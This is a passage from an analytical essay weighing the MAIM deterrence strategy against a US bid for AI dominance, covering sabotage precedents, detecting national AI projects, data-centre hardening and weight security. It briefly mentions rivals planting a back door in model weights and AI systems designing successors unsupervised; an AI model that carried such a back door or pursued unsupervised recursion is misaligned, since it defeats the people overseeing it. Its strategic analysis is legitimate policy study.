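Other sabotage followed, including explosions at Natanz and the killing of Iranian scientists. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* reports that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. Iran continued its nuclear programme despite the sabotage. In April 2021, days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than before.

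Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites openly on 13 June 2025, and also killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers and a submarine attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the sites were "obliterated". In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months. The Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. International inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60 percent. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar.

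The Iranian case, which Hendrycks and Khoja liken to MAIM, suggests that sabotage can go on for years without causing a full war, and that a determined state may continue its programme despite it. It also suggests that covert methods may not be enough, since Israel and the United States eventually bombed Iran openly. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its air defences were already badly damaged.

### Targets that can hit back

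Advocates of dominance can reply that none of this applies to the United States, because states rarely attack nuclear-armed rivals. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought such attacks were hard even to imagine, but Fuhrmann lists several that governments or officials considered. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, and Libya looked for partners to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor after the Osirak raid. Of the attacks he lists on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear sites, however, only Iraq's 1991 missile attack went beyond planning. The missiles missed, and Iraq was already losing a war when it fired them.

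Timing may be part of the explanation. Once a country has the bomb, an attacker is too late to prevent it, so there is less to gain as well as more to fear. Nobody yet has superintelligence, so an attack on an American AI project could still come in time, though the target would be a nuclear-armed state. The nearest precedent may be missile defence, which could also have cancelled a rival's deterrent. The Soviet Union objected to Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme and studied countermeasures, but did not attack it. Russia later developed new weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop.

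Fearon uses Poseidon as an example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. In 1995 he explained how a shift in power can cause a preventive war, but he now doubts that AGI would produce such a shift between nuclear powers. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A country that fell far behind in AI could still accept more risk, and it could also hide more weapons or move its missile submarines into its own lakes. If he is right, a rival facing an American lead would usually be safer rebuilding its deterrent than attacking the United States.

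Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the means of attack are more deniable and that the stakes are higher, because states can usually live with a rival's military advantage but not with a strategic monopoly. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it, and need little excuse to do the same to AI. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models.

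Some evidence suggests that a nuclear arsenal does not protect a country from sabotage. Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to infect North Korea's nuclear computers at about the time of Stuxnet, but could not reach them. North Korea had tested two nuclear bombs by the time of the attempt. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones into Russia and destroyed some of its nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and had less to lose than China would.

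The weak point in the MAIM answer is that deniable attacks tend to be small. Stuxnet stayed secret for a while and delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about a year at most, whereas the 2025 bombing did far more damage and left no doubt about who was responsible. China could probably slow an American project without much risk of nuclear war, but to stop one it might have to use methods that the United States would recognise at once.

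### RAND on AI and preventive war

Researchers at RAND have done much of the work on whether the race to AGI will lead to an attack, and they generally doubt it will. Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak titled their July 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the paper, reports the same findings.

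The commitment problem may also give the leader a reason to attack. Suppose the United States has AGI and China would have only a 10 percent chance of winning a war, rising to 50 percent once it catches up. With δ = 10, the United States would attack if c were below 3.9, almost the same limit as in the earlier example. But a country with AGI could expect much smaller losses from attacking. Such an advantage does not always lead to an attack, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly of 1945–49. Still, an American project that survived the race could give the United States its own reasons to start a war.

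Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the RAND collection edited by Mitre and colleagues, considers preventive attack the most relevant path from the AGI race to war. He thinks the race would have to give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence would have to fail. China might lack the motive. It could let the Americans reach AGI first and expect to put the technology to better use, in which case it would want to steal American research rather than wreck it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

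Even if China had a motive, Mueller expects American military power to do much to discourage a large attack, and a few small strikes would not be enough to cripple the American AI industry. But an attack below some uncertain threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, and threats do not work well against a state that expects to escape blame.

All of these judgements depend on what leaders believe about AI. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the work on preventive attack that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Experts who explain to governments what superintelligence could do might therefore give them a reason to attack. MAIM's proponents have to accept some of that risk, because its threats will not deter anyone until officials on both sides take superintelligence seriously.

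## Whether China would recognise a bid in time

Even a Chinese government that took superintelligence seriously would have to recognise an American monopoly bid before it could stop it. It would have to find the data centres, follow the research inside them, and work out what the Americans meant to do with the result. The earlier example with invented numbers combined these steps into a single 0.9 chance of detection. If China instead had a 0.99 chance of finding the data centres, a 0.75 chance of following the research, and a 0.6 chance of reading the intention correctly, its chance of doing all three would be about 0.45. Using 0.45 instead of 0.9 in the earlier example raises the project's chance of survival from 0.55 to 0.78.

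### Finding the data centres

Data centres are the part of an American bid that China could most easily detect. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 and had overtaken Colossus 2, at about 946. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

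Outsiders can make such estimates because AI chips give off so much heat that most of the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimate how much heat they can remove, and infer how much power the computers inside use. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Free satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, so an observer can spot a large site long before it opens.

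The estimates are rough. Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for New Carlisle means about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power. Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside. Chinese intelligence presumably has better satellites than a research group can hire, as well as agents on the ground. It would need the agents because AI companies' contracts to rent computing power are often secret, and Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who is using a site.

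Size does not reveal a bid either. The five largest sites that American companies plan to complete by 2028 would total about 9.1 gigawatts, more than the 7.4 gigawatts that Berg and Ho think an Apollo-scale national project would need, but different companies are building them for their own purposes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a rival that treated each new record as a warning would be constantly alarmed.

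### Following the research

A data centre looks much the same from above whatever its owner is computing. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training workloads analysed. Researchers gave most of the freed capacity to other models, so the total hardly changed, and heat measurements from the cooling towers would probably not have revealed the shift.

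The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made this kind of difficulty his main objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He argues that computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress because new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals, surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress may also come in bursts, so a lab could make and use a breakthrough before foreign analysts understood what had happened. At least a dozen American labs work on the most advanced models, some at several sites. Both governments would also have reason to hide their progress or spread false information that understated it.

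Much of Arnold's argument is about how well the United States can watch China. He thinks China can watch the United States more easily, because American labs have lax security, an open society gives foreign spies more room to work, and leading Chinese companies have close ties to a state that can watch its own citizens more freely. His argument therefore weakens the case for MAIM less when the bid is American than when it is Chinese.

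Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the same weakness, as they think well-resourced states can already access most labs' information. Governments could later add checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already suggested AI-assisted verification, and Arnold objected that the tools did not exist yet and might arrive too late. Such checks would also need the builder's cooperation, which a country making a monopoly bid is unlikely to give. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a refusal as evidence of bad intentions, but a company may refuse inspectors simply to protect its trade secrets.

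Even evaluators who have a developer's cooperation find AI progress hard to measure. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic gave it internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, but according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the published report. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

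A Chinese spy might see what METR had to leave out, but would still have to interpret it. The episode also illustrates Arnold's point that spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it. Most of the evidence that would let China judge how close the Americans were would also help it catch up.

### What the companies' own figures show

MAIM's proposed red line is an intelligence recursion, and American companies now publish figures on how far they have automated their research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop considered automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise, though they disagreed about how likely that was.

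In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from an index that uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, at which Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90 percent of the work was at that level or higher.

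None of the work was at AL5. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

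OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. But OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and that high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Its staff still set the research priorities. The automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would be much closer to the red line, because it could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

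Neither company's figures show a recursion, because a recursion requires AI systems to design their successors with nobody directing them. A company could automate 95 percent of its research tasks and still have people decide what to train next. A recursion could also begin without being evident in the figures. If Anthropic handed 2 percent of its research to a system that designed its successors unaided, the AL5 share would be only 2 percent, and the share that Claude "leads" might not change. Counts of output are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged in 2021–25, but OpenAI warns that the relationship between code and research progress is uncertain.

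The companies can also stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. Chinese analysts might draw a similar conclusion if Anthropic dropped its index, but Anthropic could have other reasons to say less, such as its preparations to sell shares on the stock market.

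### Telling a business from a bid

Under the MAIM argument, China might not need to know American intentions, because a superintelligence would endanger China no matter who built it. If Chinese intelligence had clear evidence of a recursion, the motive would matter little. But if it could see only large data centres and rising automation, it would have to guess their purpose or treat the whole American AI industry as a target.

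Some signs would be more informative than a new building, though all of them have innocent explanations.

| What China might see | Why it could indicate a bid | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Washington pools several companies' chips | A national project would need them | An emergency, such as a war over Taiwan |
| Leading researchers move to a secure site | Aschenbrenner expects this of a government project | Protection against theft |
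| A company withholds its best model | The state wants sole use of it | The model is unsafe or costs too much to run |
| Companies stop reporting on automation | Officials have classified the work | Commercial secrecy |

Safety measures are especially easy to misread. OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments because it feared what the model could do, but a secret military programme would have taken similar steps.

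Suppose Beijing begins with a 5 percent belief that a bid is under way, and each of these signs is four times as likely if there is a bid as if there isn't. One sign raises the probability to about 17 percent, and three independent signs raise it to about 77 percent. In the earlier model of a declining state, assuming a bid would certainly succeed, 17 percent justifies an attack only if Beijing would lose very little by it (c below about 0.3), while 77 percent justifies one with losses about ten times as large. A new data centre would hardly change the probability, since companies are building them anyway. The signs are probably not independent, because one safety scare could lead a company to withhold a model, tighten security and stop publishing in the same week.

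Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, warns in an essay for the Modern War Institute that private companies could develop crucial military technology without the American government's knowledge. If China discovered such a project, it might wrongly think that Washington had ordered it.

### What China thinks of the race

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. They argue by analogy and cite no Chinese sources, and the public evidence is mixed.

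Some evidence suggests that China wants AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing it while guarding against the risks, though the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". DeepSeek's founder has called AGI his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. William Hannas and colleagues argue in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China is also pursuing another route to AGI, through AI that learns from the physical world as it is deployed across a city.

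The Chinese government's main plans are more about using AI than about reaching superintelligence first. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 percent use of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence. In January 2026, eWeek reported in *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations of overtaking the United States.

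Chinese leaders have reason to be cautious. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. One site is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. But a government that doubted it could win might prefer sabotage to racing.

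Chinese officials have long complained that American chip controls are meant to hold back their country's development. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He did not name the United States, and he proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

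Li was complaining about exclusion from a valuable technology, a much smaller grievance than the loss of a nuclear deterrent. Chinese leaders may privately have graver fears. If they don't, they probably see the American build-out as industrial policy and could be slow to recognise a bid. But they already suspect Washington of trying to keep China down, so if they came to believe in superintelligence, they would probably assume the worst about whatever they saw.

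### A race with no clear moment to strike

When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Rehman writes that some senior American officials still did not want to believe the evidence. He doesn't expect such clear evidence when the first superintelligence appears, and thinks people may recognise it only gradually.

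An advocate of dominance can use this to answer MAIM. The United States would give China much less reason to attack by letting its companies compete than by announcing a national project and filling a desert compound with requisitioned chips. Each new model would be somewhat better than the last, and most would be on sale around the world, so an attack would never be obviously justified. Waiting another month for better intelligence would always seem sensible to China, until the American lead was too large to reverse.

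But China's leaders could foresee this too. If they expected clear evidence to come too late, they might choose an earlier and cruder trigger based on buildings, which they can see most easily. A limit of two gigawatts per site would be simple to check by satellite, but Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should exceed it in 2028 through ordinary commercial expansion.

In Arnold's example of how a mistake could happen, a government sees its rival stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that superintelligence is near, when the rival is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The government can wait for more information or attack at once, and it has more reason to attack first if it thinks its rival is making the same calculation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could plausibly cause early or miscalculated escalation, but they attribute this risk to the race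 to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their policy, but it does not help advocates of dominance, who want the United States to race.

The gradual approach therefore works best for a country that really is making a bid and wants to hide it. If American companies are only building a business, the United States gains nothing from China's confusion and may lose a data centre because of it. Rehman suggests that American officials at least temper their talk of AI wonder weapons.

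## Whether a national project could be protected

A rival that recognised an American bid in time would still have to be able to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues think a great power could do so, and that the builder could not feasibly prevent it. Advocates of dominance can reply that the United States should harden the project by making it more difficult to damage and quicker to repair. In the earlier example with invented numbers, halving each sabotage attempt's chance of success raised the project's chance of survival from 0.55 to 0.70. Hardening would therefore help considerably, provided the United States did not lose its lead while doing it.

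Hendrycks and colleagues write that nothing currently protects an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, so a builder might try to put one deep underground. They expect this to take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and to push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, some of which would otherwise buy chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be far more complicated than cooling the smaller underground installations that already exist. Enlarging the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be close to impossible. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, and insiders and hackers would remain a danger after it opened.

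They do not show how they reached these figures, and the cost now looks like the weaker part of the case because four American technology companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. Time is a bigger problem. Harris and Harris write that an ordinary data centre can take well over a year to build, so a buried one would need at least three years and perhaps more than five. The extra time alone would use up the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants.

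### What Gladstone found

Harris and Harris, the brothers from Gladstone AI, want the United States to have a lasting lead, but they agree with MAIM's proponents that current projects are easy to sabotage. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component of a roughly $2 billion data centre. The site's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. The brothers blacked out the method, so outsiders cannot check the estimate, which depends on the judgement of a few people. They write that fixing this weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Such a low cost suggests nobody had looked for the weakness, so the example is poor evidence that data centres are impossible to defend.

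Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also reports two incidents that the brothers heard about. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on a single component failed, but would have closed a similar site for months if it had worked.

Dependence on foreign suppliers would be harder to fix. Most American electrical substations contain Chinese parts, and some data centre components have no maker outside China. Many of these parts are back-ordered for years, so China could prolong an outage by shipping replacements slowly. In 2025 Taiwan did nearly all the packaging of AI chips, the step that connects them to their memory. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that only full control of the supply chain, from the mine to final assembly, would guarantee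 security. Moving even the critical parts of it to the United States or its allies would take years. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (June 2026) reported that American companies still regularly bought circuit boards, optical parts and liquid cooling equipment from China.

Staff are also a security risk. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and that many are Chinese nationals. Intelligence professionals told them that the Chinese government pressures these nationals, and some American citizens of Chinese origin, through their relatives and property in China. Harris and Harris want vetting and monitoring to be as strict as in a weapons programme. But excluding every researcher with family in China would deprive the project of some of its best staff, so they also propose faster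 clearances and wider use of a scheme that lets the national laboratories hire foreigners.

They trace much of the poor security to a culture that prizes speed. A former OpenAI researcher said that two flaws together made it possible to reach and copy some of the company's most sensitive work, and that they went unfixed for months. OpenAI told TIME that the claims "appear outdated" and that a board committee oversees its security programme.

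Perrigo calls the Gladstone report hawkish in tone but neutral on whether the United States should begin a national project. Several teams have studied whether an existing data centre could be brought up to the necessary standard, and their preliminary conclusion is that it could not. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets". The Harris brothers therefore want work to start early on a secure new site far from cities. They argue that the country could still use the data centres if superintelligence turned out to be decades away. They do not expect any site to be impenetrable, and they would combine the new one with operations against rivals' projects.

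The fastest plans for a national project would make this advice hard to follow. Berg and Ho's estimate of a two-year gain depends partly on pooling chips that companies already own, and those chips are in the buildings that Gladstone thinks nobody can secure. The government would have to train its models there or wait for new sites. Harris and Harris concede that a late start would force a hurried retrofit. More than a year after their warning, the American Security Project found that the government had still not produced the high-security data centre standards that Trump's AI Action Plan called for.

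### Security levels for model weights

In 2024 RAND published a scale of security levels (SLs) for protecting model weights from theft, and Harris and Harris use its upper levels. SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 should stop even those agencies' top-priority operations. It requires, among other things, storing the weights on a completely isolated network, inspecting devices rigorously and verifying key hardware.

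The brothers think superintelligence would almost certainly need SL5. In early 2025 an expert who works with the leading laboratories told them that the next generation of models might already need SL4, and that reaching it would take 18 months to two years and a massive investment. On that estimate, a company that began in April 2025 would reach SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027. Reaching SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

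Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the laboratories have got with security. OpenAI did not specify a security level in its statement to TIME, and its tighter security for Astra does not by itself show which attackers it could now keep out. Outsiders also cannot rely on the law to set a minimum. According to the American Security Project, no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

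RAND's scale also covers only theft. A missile could still destroy the chips at a laboratory that had reached SL5, and Gladstone criticizes the scale partly for this reason.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. This was the first real test of how data centres withstand a military attack. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly and damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The guards, fences and cameras that protected the sites from intruders could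 not stop drones.

AWS divides each region into at least three zones, physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other, so that one can take over if another loses a data centre. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* says that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site. In September, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or whatever data they could still copy.

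The attacks support the claim that a state can disable data centres for a long time. AI sites may be even more exposed, because they tend to be far larger than the cloud facilities Iran hit. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* makes this point and estimates that AI sites cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt.

Iran's strikes in the Gulf are strong evidence that data centres are fragile, but much weaker evidence that China could reach one in Nebraska. Iran was already at war and answering an attack, its targets were within about 200 miles, and it sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE. China would be starting a war, and it would have to attack across an ocean or smuggle weapons into the United States, as Ukraine did in Russia.

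The UAE has responded by considering the kind of hardening that Hendrycks and colleagues call impractical. It had planned a single five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that it will now probably spread the data centres across the country, and may put some underground and protect them with air defences. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* also lists blast-resistant concrete, jamming equipment and mountain sites for military data. The sources are anonymous, and Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, the company leading the project, said work was going as planned. If the reports are right, a government under attack thinks partial protection is worth paying for.

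### Burial, dispersal, spare capacity and backups

| Measure | What it protects | Cost in speed | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | Chips and buildings, against drones and missiles | Several more years of construction | The site while it is unfinished; later, insiders, hackers and suppliers |
| Dispersal over many sites | Most of the project, if a rival hits one site | Slower training | The links between sites, and more places to guard |
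| Spare capacity | The ability to resume work | Chips and electricity stand idle | Both copies, if they share a hidden fault |
| Backups of weights | Finished models and saved stages of training | Almost none | The chips needed to run or improve the models, and more copies to steal |

Spreading training across several sites slows it because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and distance delays the exchange. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran*, a French trade press article, says that the same budget spread over several sites often buys a smaller amount of useful computing and makes training runs longer. The Bahrain case suggests that sites a short distance apart can fail together, so protection from attack requires long links, which slow training the most. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between campuses in different states would be too vulnerable to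 be viable, even over dedicated fibre.

Whether dispersal saves time depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 24 months at one site and that an attack would close a site for 12. Spreading the chips equally over five sites reduces the speed of work by a fifth, so the project takes 30 months. An attack on the single site would bring its total to 36 months, while an attack on one of the five would add only 2.4 months, for a total of 32.4. If p is the chance of such an attack, dispersal is faster on average when

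24 + 12p > 30 + 2.4p, that is, when p > 0.625.

If dispersal reduced the speed by only 5 percent, the threshold would fall to about 0.13. Both results assume that saved work survives and that the rival hits only one site. A rival that could hit all five sites, or cut the links between them, would remove most of the benefit.

Spare capacity is simpler but very expensive, because full redundancy means duplicating everything, including the AI chips. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 7.4-gigawatt project that Berg and Ho imagine would cost $370 billion, and a duplicate would cost the same again. Electricity may be harder to get than money, since about 60 percent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, according to the American Security Project. A government in a race would also be tempted to train on the second set of chips, which would leave it without a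 spare.

Basic protection is cheap compared with computing. The American Security Project estimates that closing the current gaps by 2030 would cost at least $500 billion for additional computing but only $2 billion for cyber and physical defences.

None of the four measures secures the supply of power and water. American officials reported in February 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to US energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. Harris and Harris think a project could generate three to five gigawatts on site with gas turbines if the government set aside concerns about carbon emissions. The project would then depend less on the grid, but it would still need a supply of gas.

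### When a delay becomes a defeat

A project that can restart in months has only been slowed, and how much the delay matters depends on its lead. If both countries otherwise advance at the same pace, a 12-month outage cuts a two-year American lead to one year and turns a six-month lead into a six-month deficit. Backups matter a great deal because a project that has lost its weights as well as its chips has to repeat the training. In the AWS case, customers with copies elsewhere could carry on.

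Replacement parts matter nearly as much. The DX priority rating that the US-China commission proposed would put the project ahead of other American buyers, but it would not compel Chinese manufacturers to supply transformers.

Theft combined with sabotage could let China overtake an American project, not just delay it. Former American intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that China might wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, copy its work, quietly sabotage what remained and finish the job itself. The Americans could return to their backups, but China would already have copied the work. Covert tampering could be worse, because the project could appear to have succeeded and any backup of a corrupted model would be corrupted too. A former Israeli cyber operative warned the brothers of an American superweapon with a Chinese or Russian back door in its weights.

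MAIM's proponents need sabotage only to delay a project, since several delays of a year might allow enough time to reach the agreement they hope for. But a government with money and intact backups would probably rebuild somewhere safer after the first attack, as Iraq moved its nuclear work out of sight after Osirak. Each later delay would then be harder for China to cause. The evidence supports the premise that a rival could interrupt an American project, at least one that uses today's data centres, but gives much less support to the claim that it could keep doing so.

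### Hardening as a signal

Successful hardening could itself provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the missile defences that the superpowers limited in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. A fortified data centre would take away a rival's means of stopping a monopoly bid, much as a missile shield would take away its means of retaliation. They think even rumours of fortification could convince a rival that a bid was under way. Construction would also take years, and if China expected a buried site to be invulnerable once finished, it would have a strong reason to act before then.

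The comparison is weaker for other kinds of protection. A missile interceptor has one main purpose, but a company might vet its staff, encrypt its models and inspect its equipment just to keep thieves out. Hendrycks and colleagues want some of these measures because they fear that terrorists will steal dangerous models. They would need laboratories to be secure against terrorists but open to sabotage by great powers, which roughly means SL3 without SL4 or SL5. Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that this line is hard to draw, because states often train or support terrorist groups, and stopping those groups takes many of the measures in the higher levels.

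Harris and Harris argue that a country in a race cannot protect its model weights from theft without also protecting its data centres from destruction. If a rival destroyed the secure site, the Americans would have to stop work and let the rival pull ahead, or move to a less secure site where the rival could steal the model. An advocate of dominance can therefore present hardening data centres as ordinary security, with no hostile purpose.

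But the argument works only for a country in a race, as the brothers acknowledge in a footnote that credits Hendrycks. If the United States and China were only trying to stop each other from reaching superintelligence, an attack might interrupt American work, but the weights would be safe in storage and nobody would have to move to a weaker site. Data centres need protection from missiles as well as thieves only if the United States wants to keep going after an attack, and that intention is what would worry China.

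Governments could try to separate the two purposes by allowing vetting, encryption and guards while banning deep burial and missile defences around data centres. Both sides could also accept remote sites. Hendrycks and colleagues favour them because an attack would not endanger cities, and Harris and Harris favour them because spies would find them harder to approach. A country content with a modest lead could tolerate those rules, but one seeking a monopoly could not, because its most important site would stay within reach of a missile.

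## Replies that rely on retaliation, speed or disabling the rival first

Advocates of dominance who accept that no data centre is safe from a missile can still argue that China would not dare to fire one, would not have time to, or would be too busy repairing its own project. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers propose both threatening retaliation and disabling China's project. The argument from speed is a reconstruction that combines Aschenbrenner's expectation of very fast progress with an objection David Abecassis raised against MAIM. Aschenbrenner mostly treats speed as a danger.

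### Threatening retaliation

In a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner said that the United States would probably have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation. He compared them to West Berlin, which Eisenhower and Kennedy protected by repeatedly threatening the Soviet Union with all-out nuclear war. He called threatening retaliation "a terrible option", but expected it to be the only one if the race was close. He also conceded that China might find a way to attack without revealing itself.

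The Harris brothers argue that good security would help the United States retaliate. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Edouard Harris said that the United States could do little to stop a cruise missile fired from offshore, but would see it and could respond. He said good security would make the same true of quieter attacks, because China would have to commit so many resources that American intelligence would notice. In their report, the brothers therefore want data centres secure enough to make attacks attributable.

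Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, similarly calls on the United States and Britain to deter aggression "on the path to AGI" in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025). He wants contingency plans for commando raids, hypersonic missiles and attempts to assassinate leading researchers. He also wants faster work on Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme. He does not specify how the United States should respond to an attack.

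All of these threats work better against open attacks than covert ones. Let G be what China would gain from an attack, P the damage that American retaliation would do, a the chance that the United States identifies China as the attacker, and r the chance that it then retaliates. China has reason to hold back if

arP > G, that is, if P > G / (ar).

With invented numbers, a missile strike might have a = 1 and r = 0.9, so the punishment would need to be only 1.1 times the gain. For covert sabotage with a = 0.3 and r = 0.5, it would need to be nearly seven times the gain. Threatening a larger punishment might not help, because China might not believe the threat. If the United States threatened ten times the damage but China thought it was only one-twentieth as likely to follow through, the threat would be half as strong.

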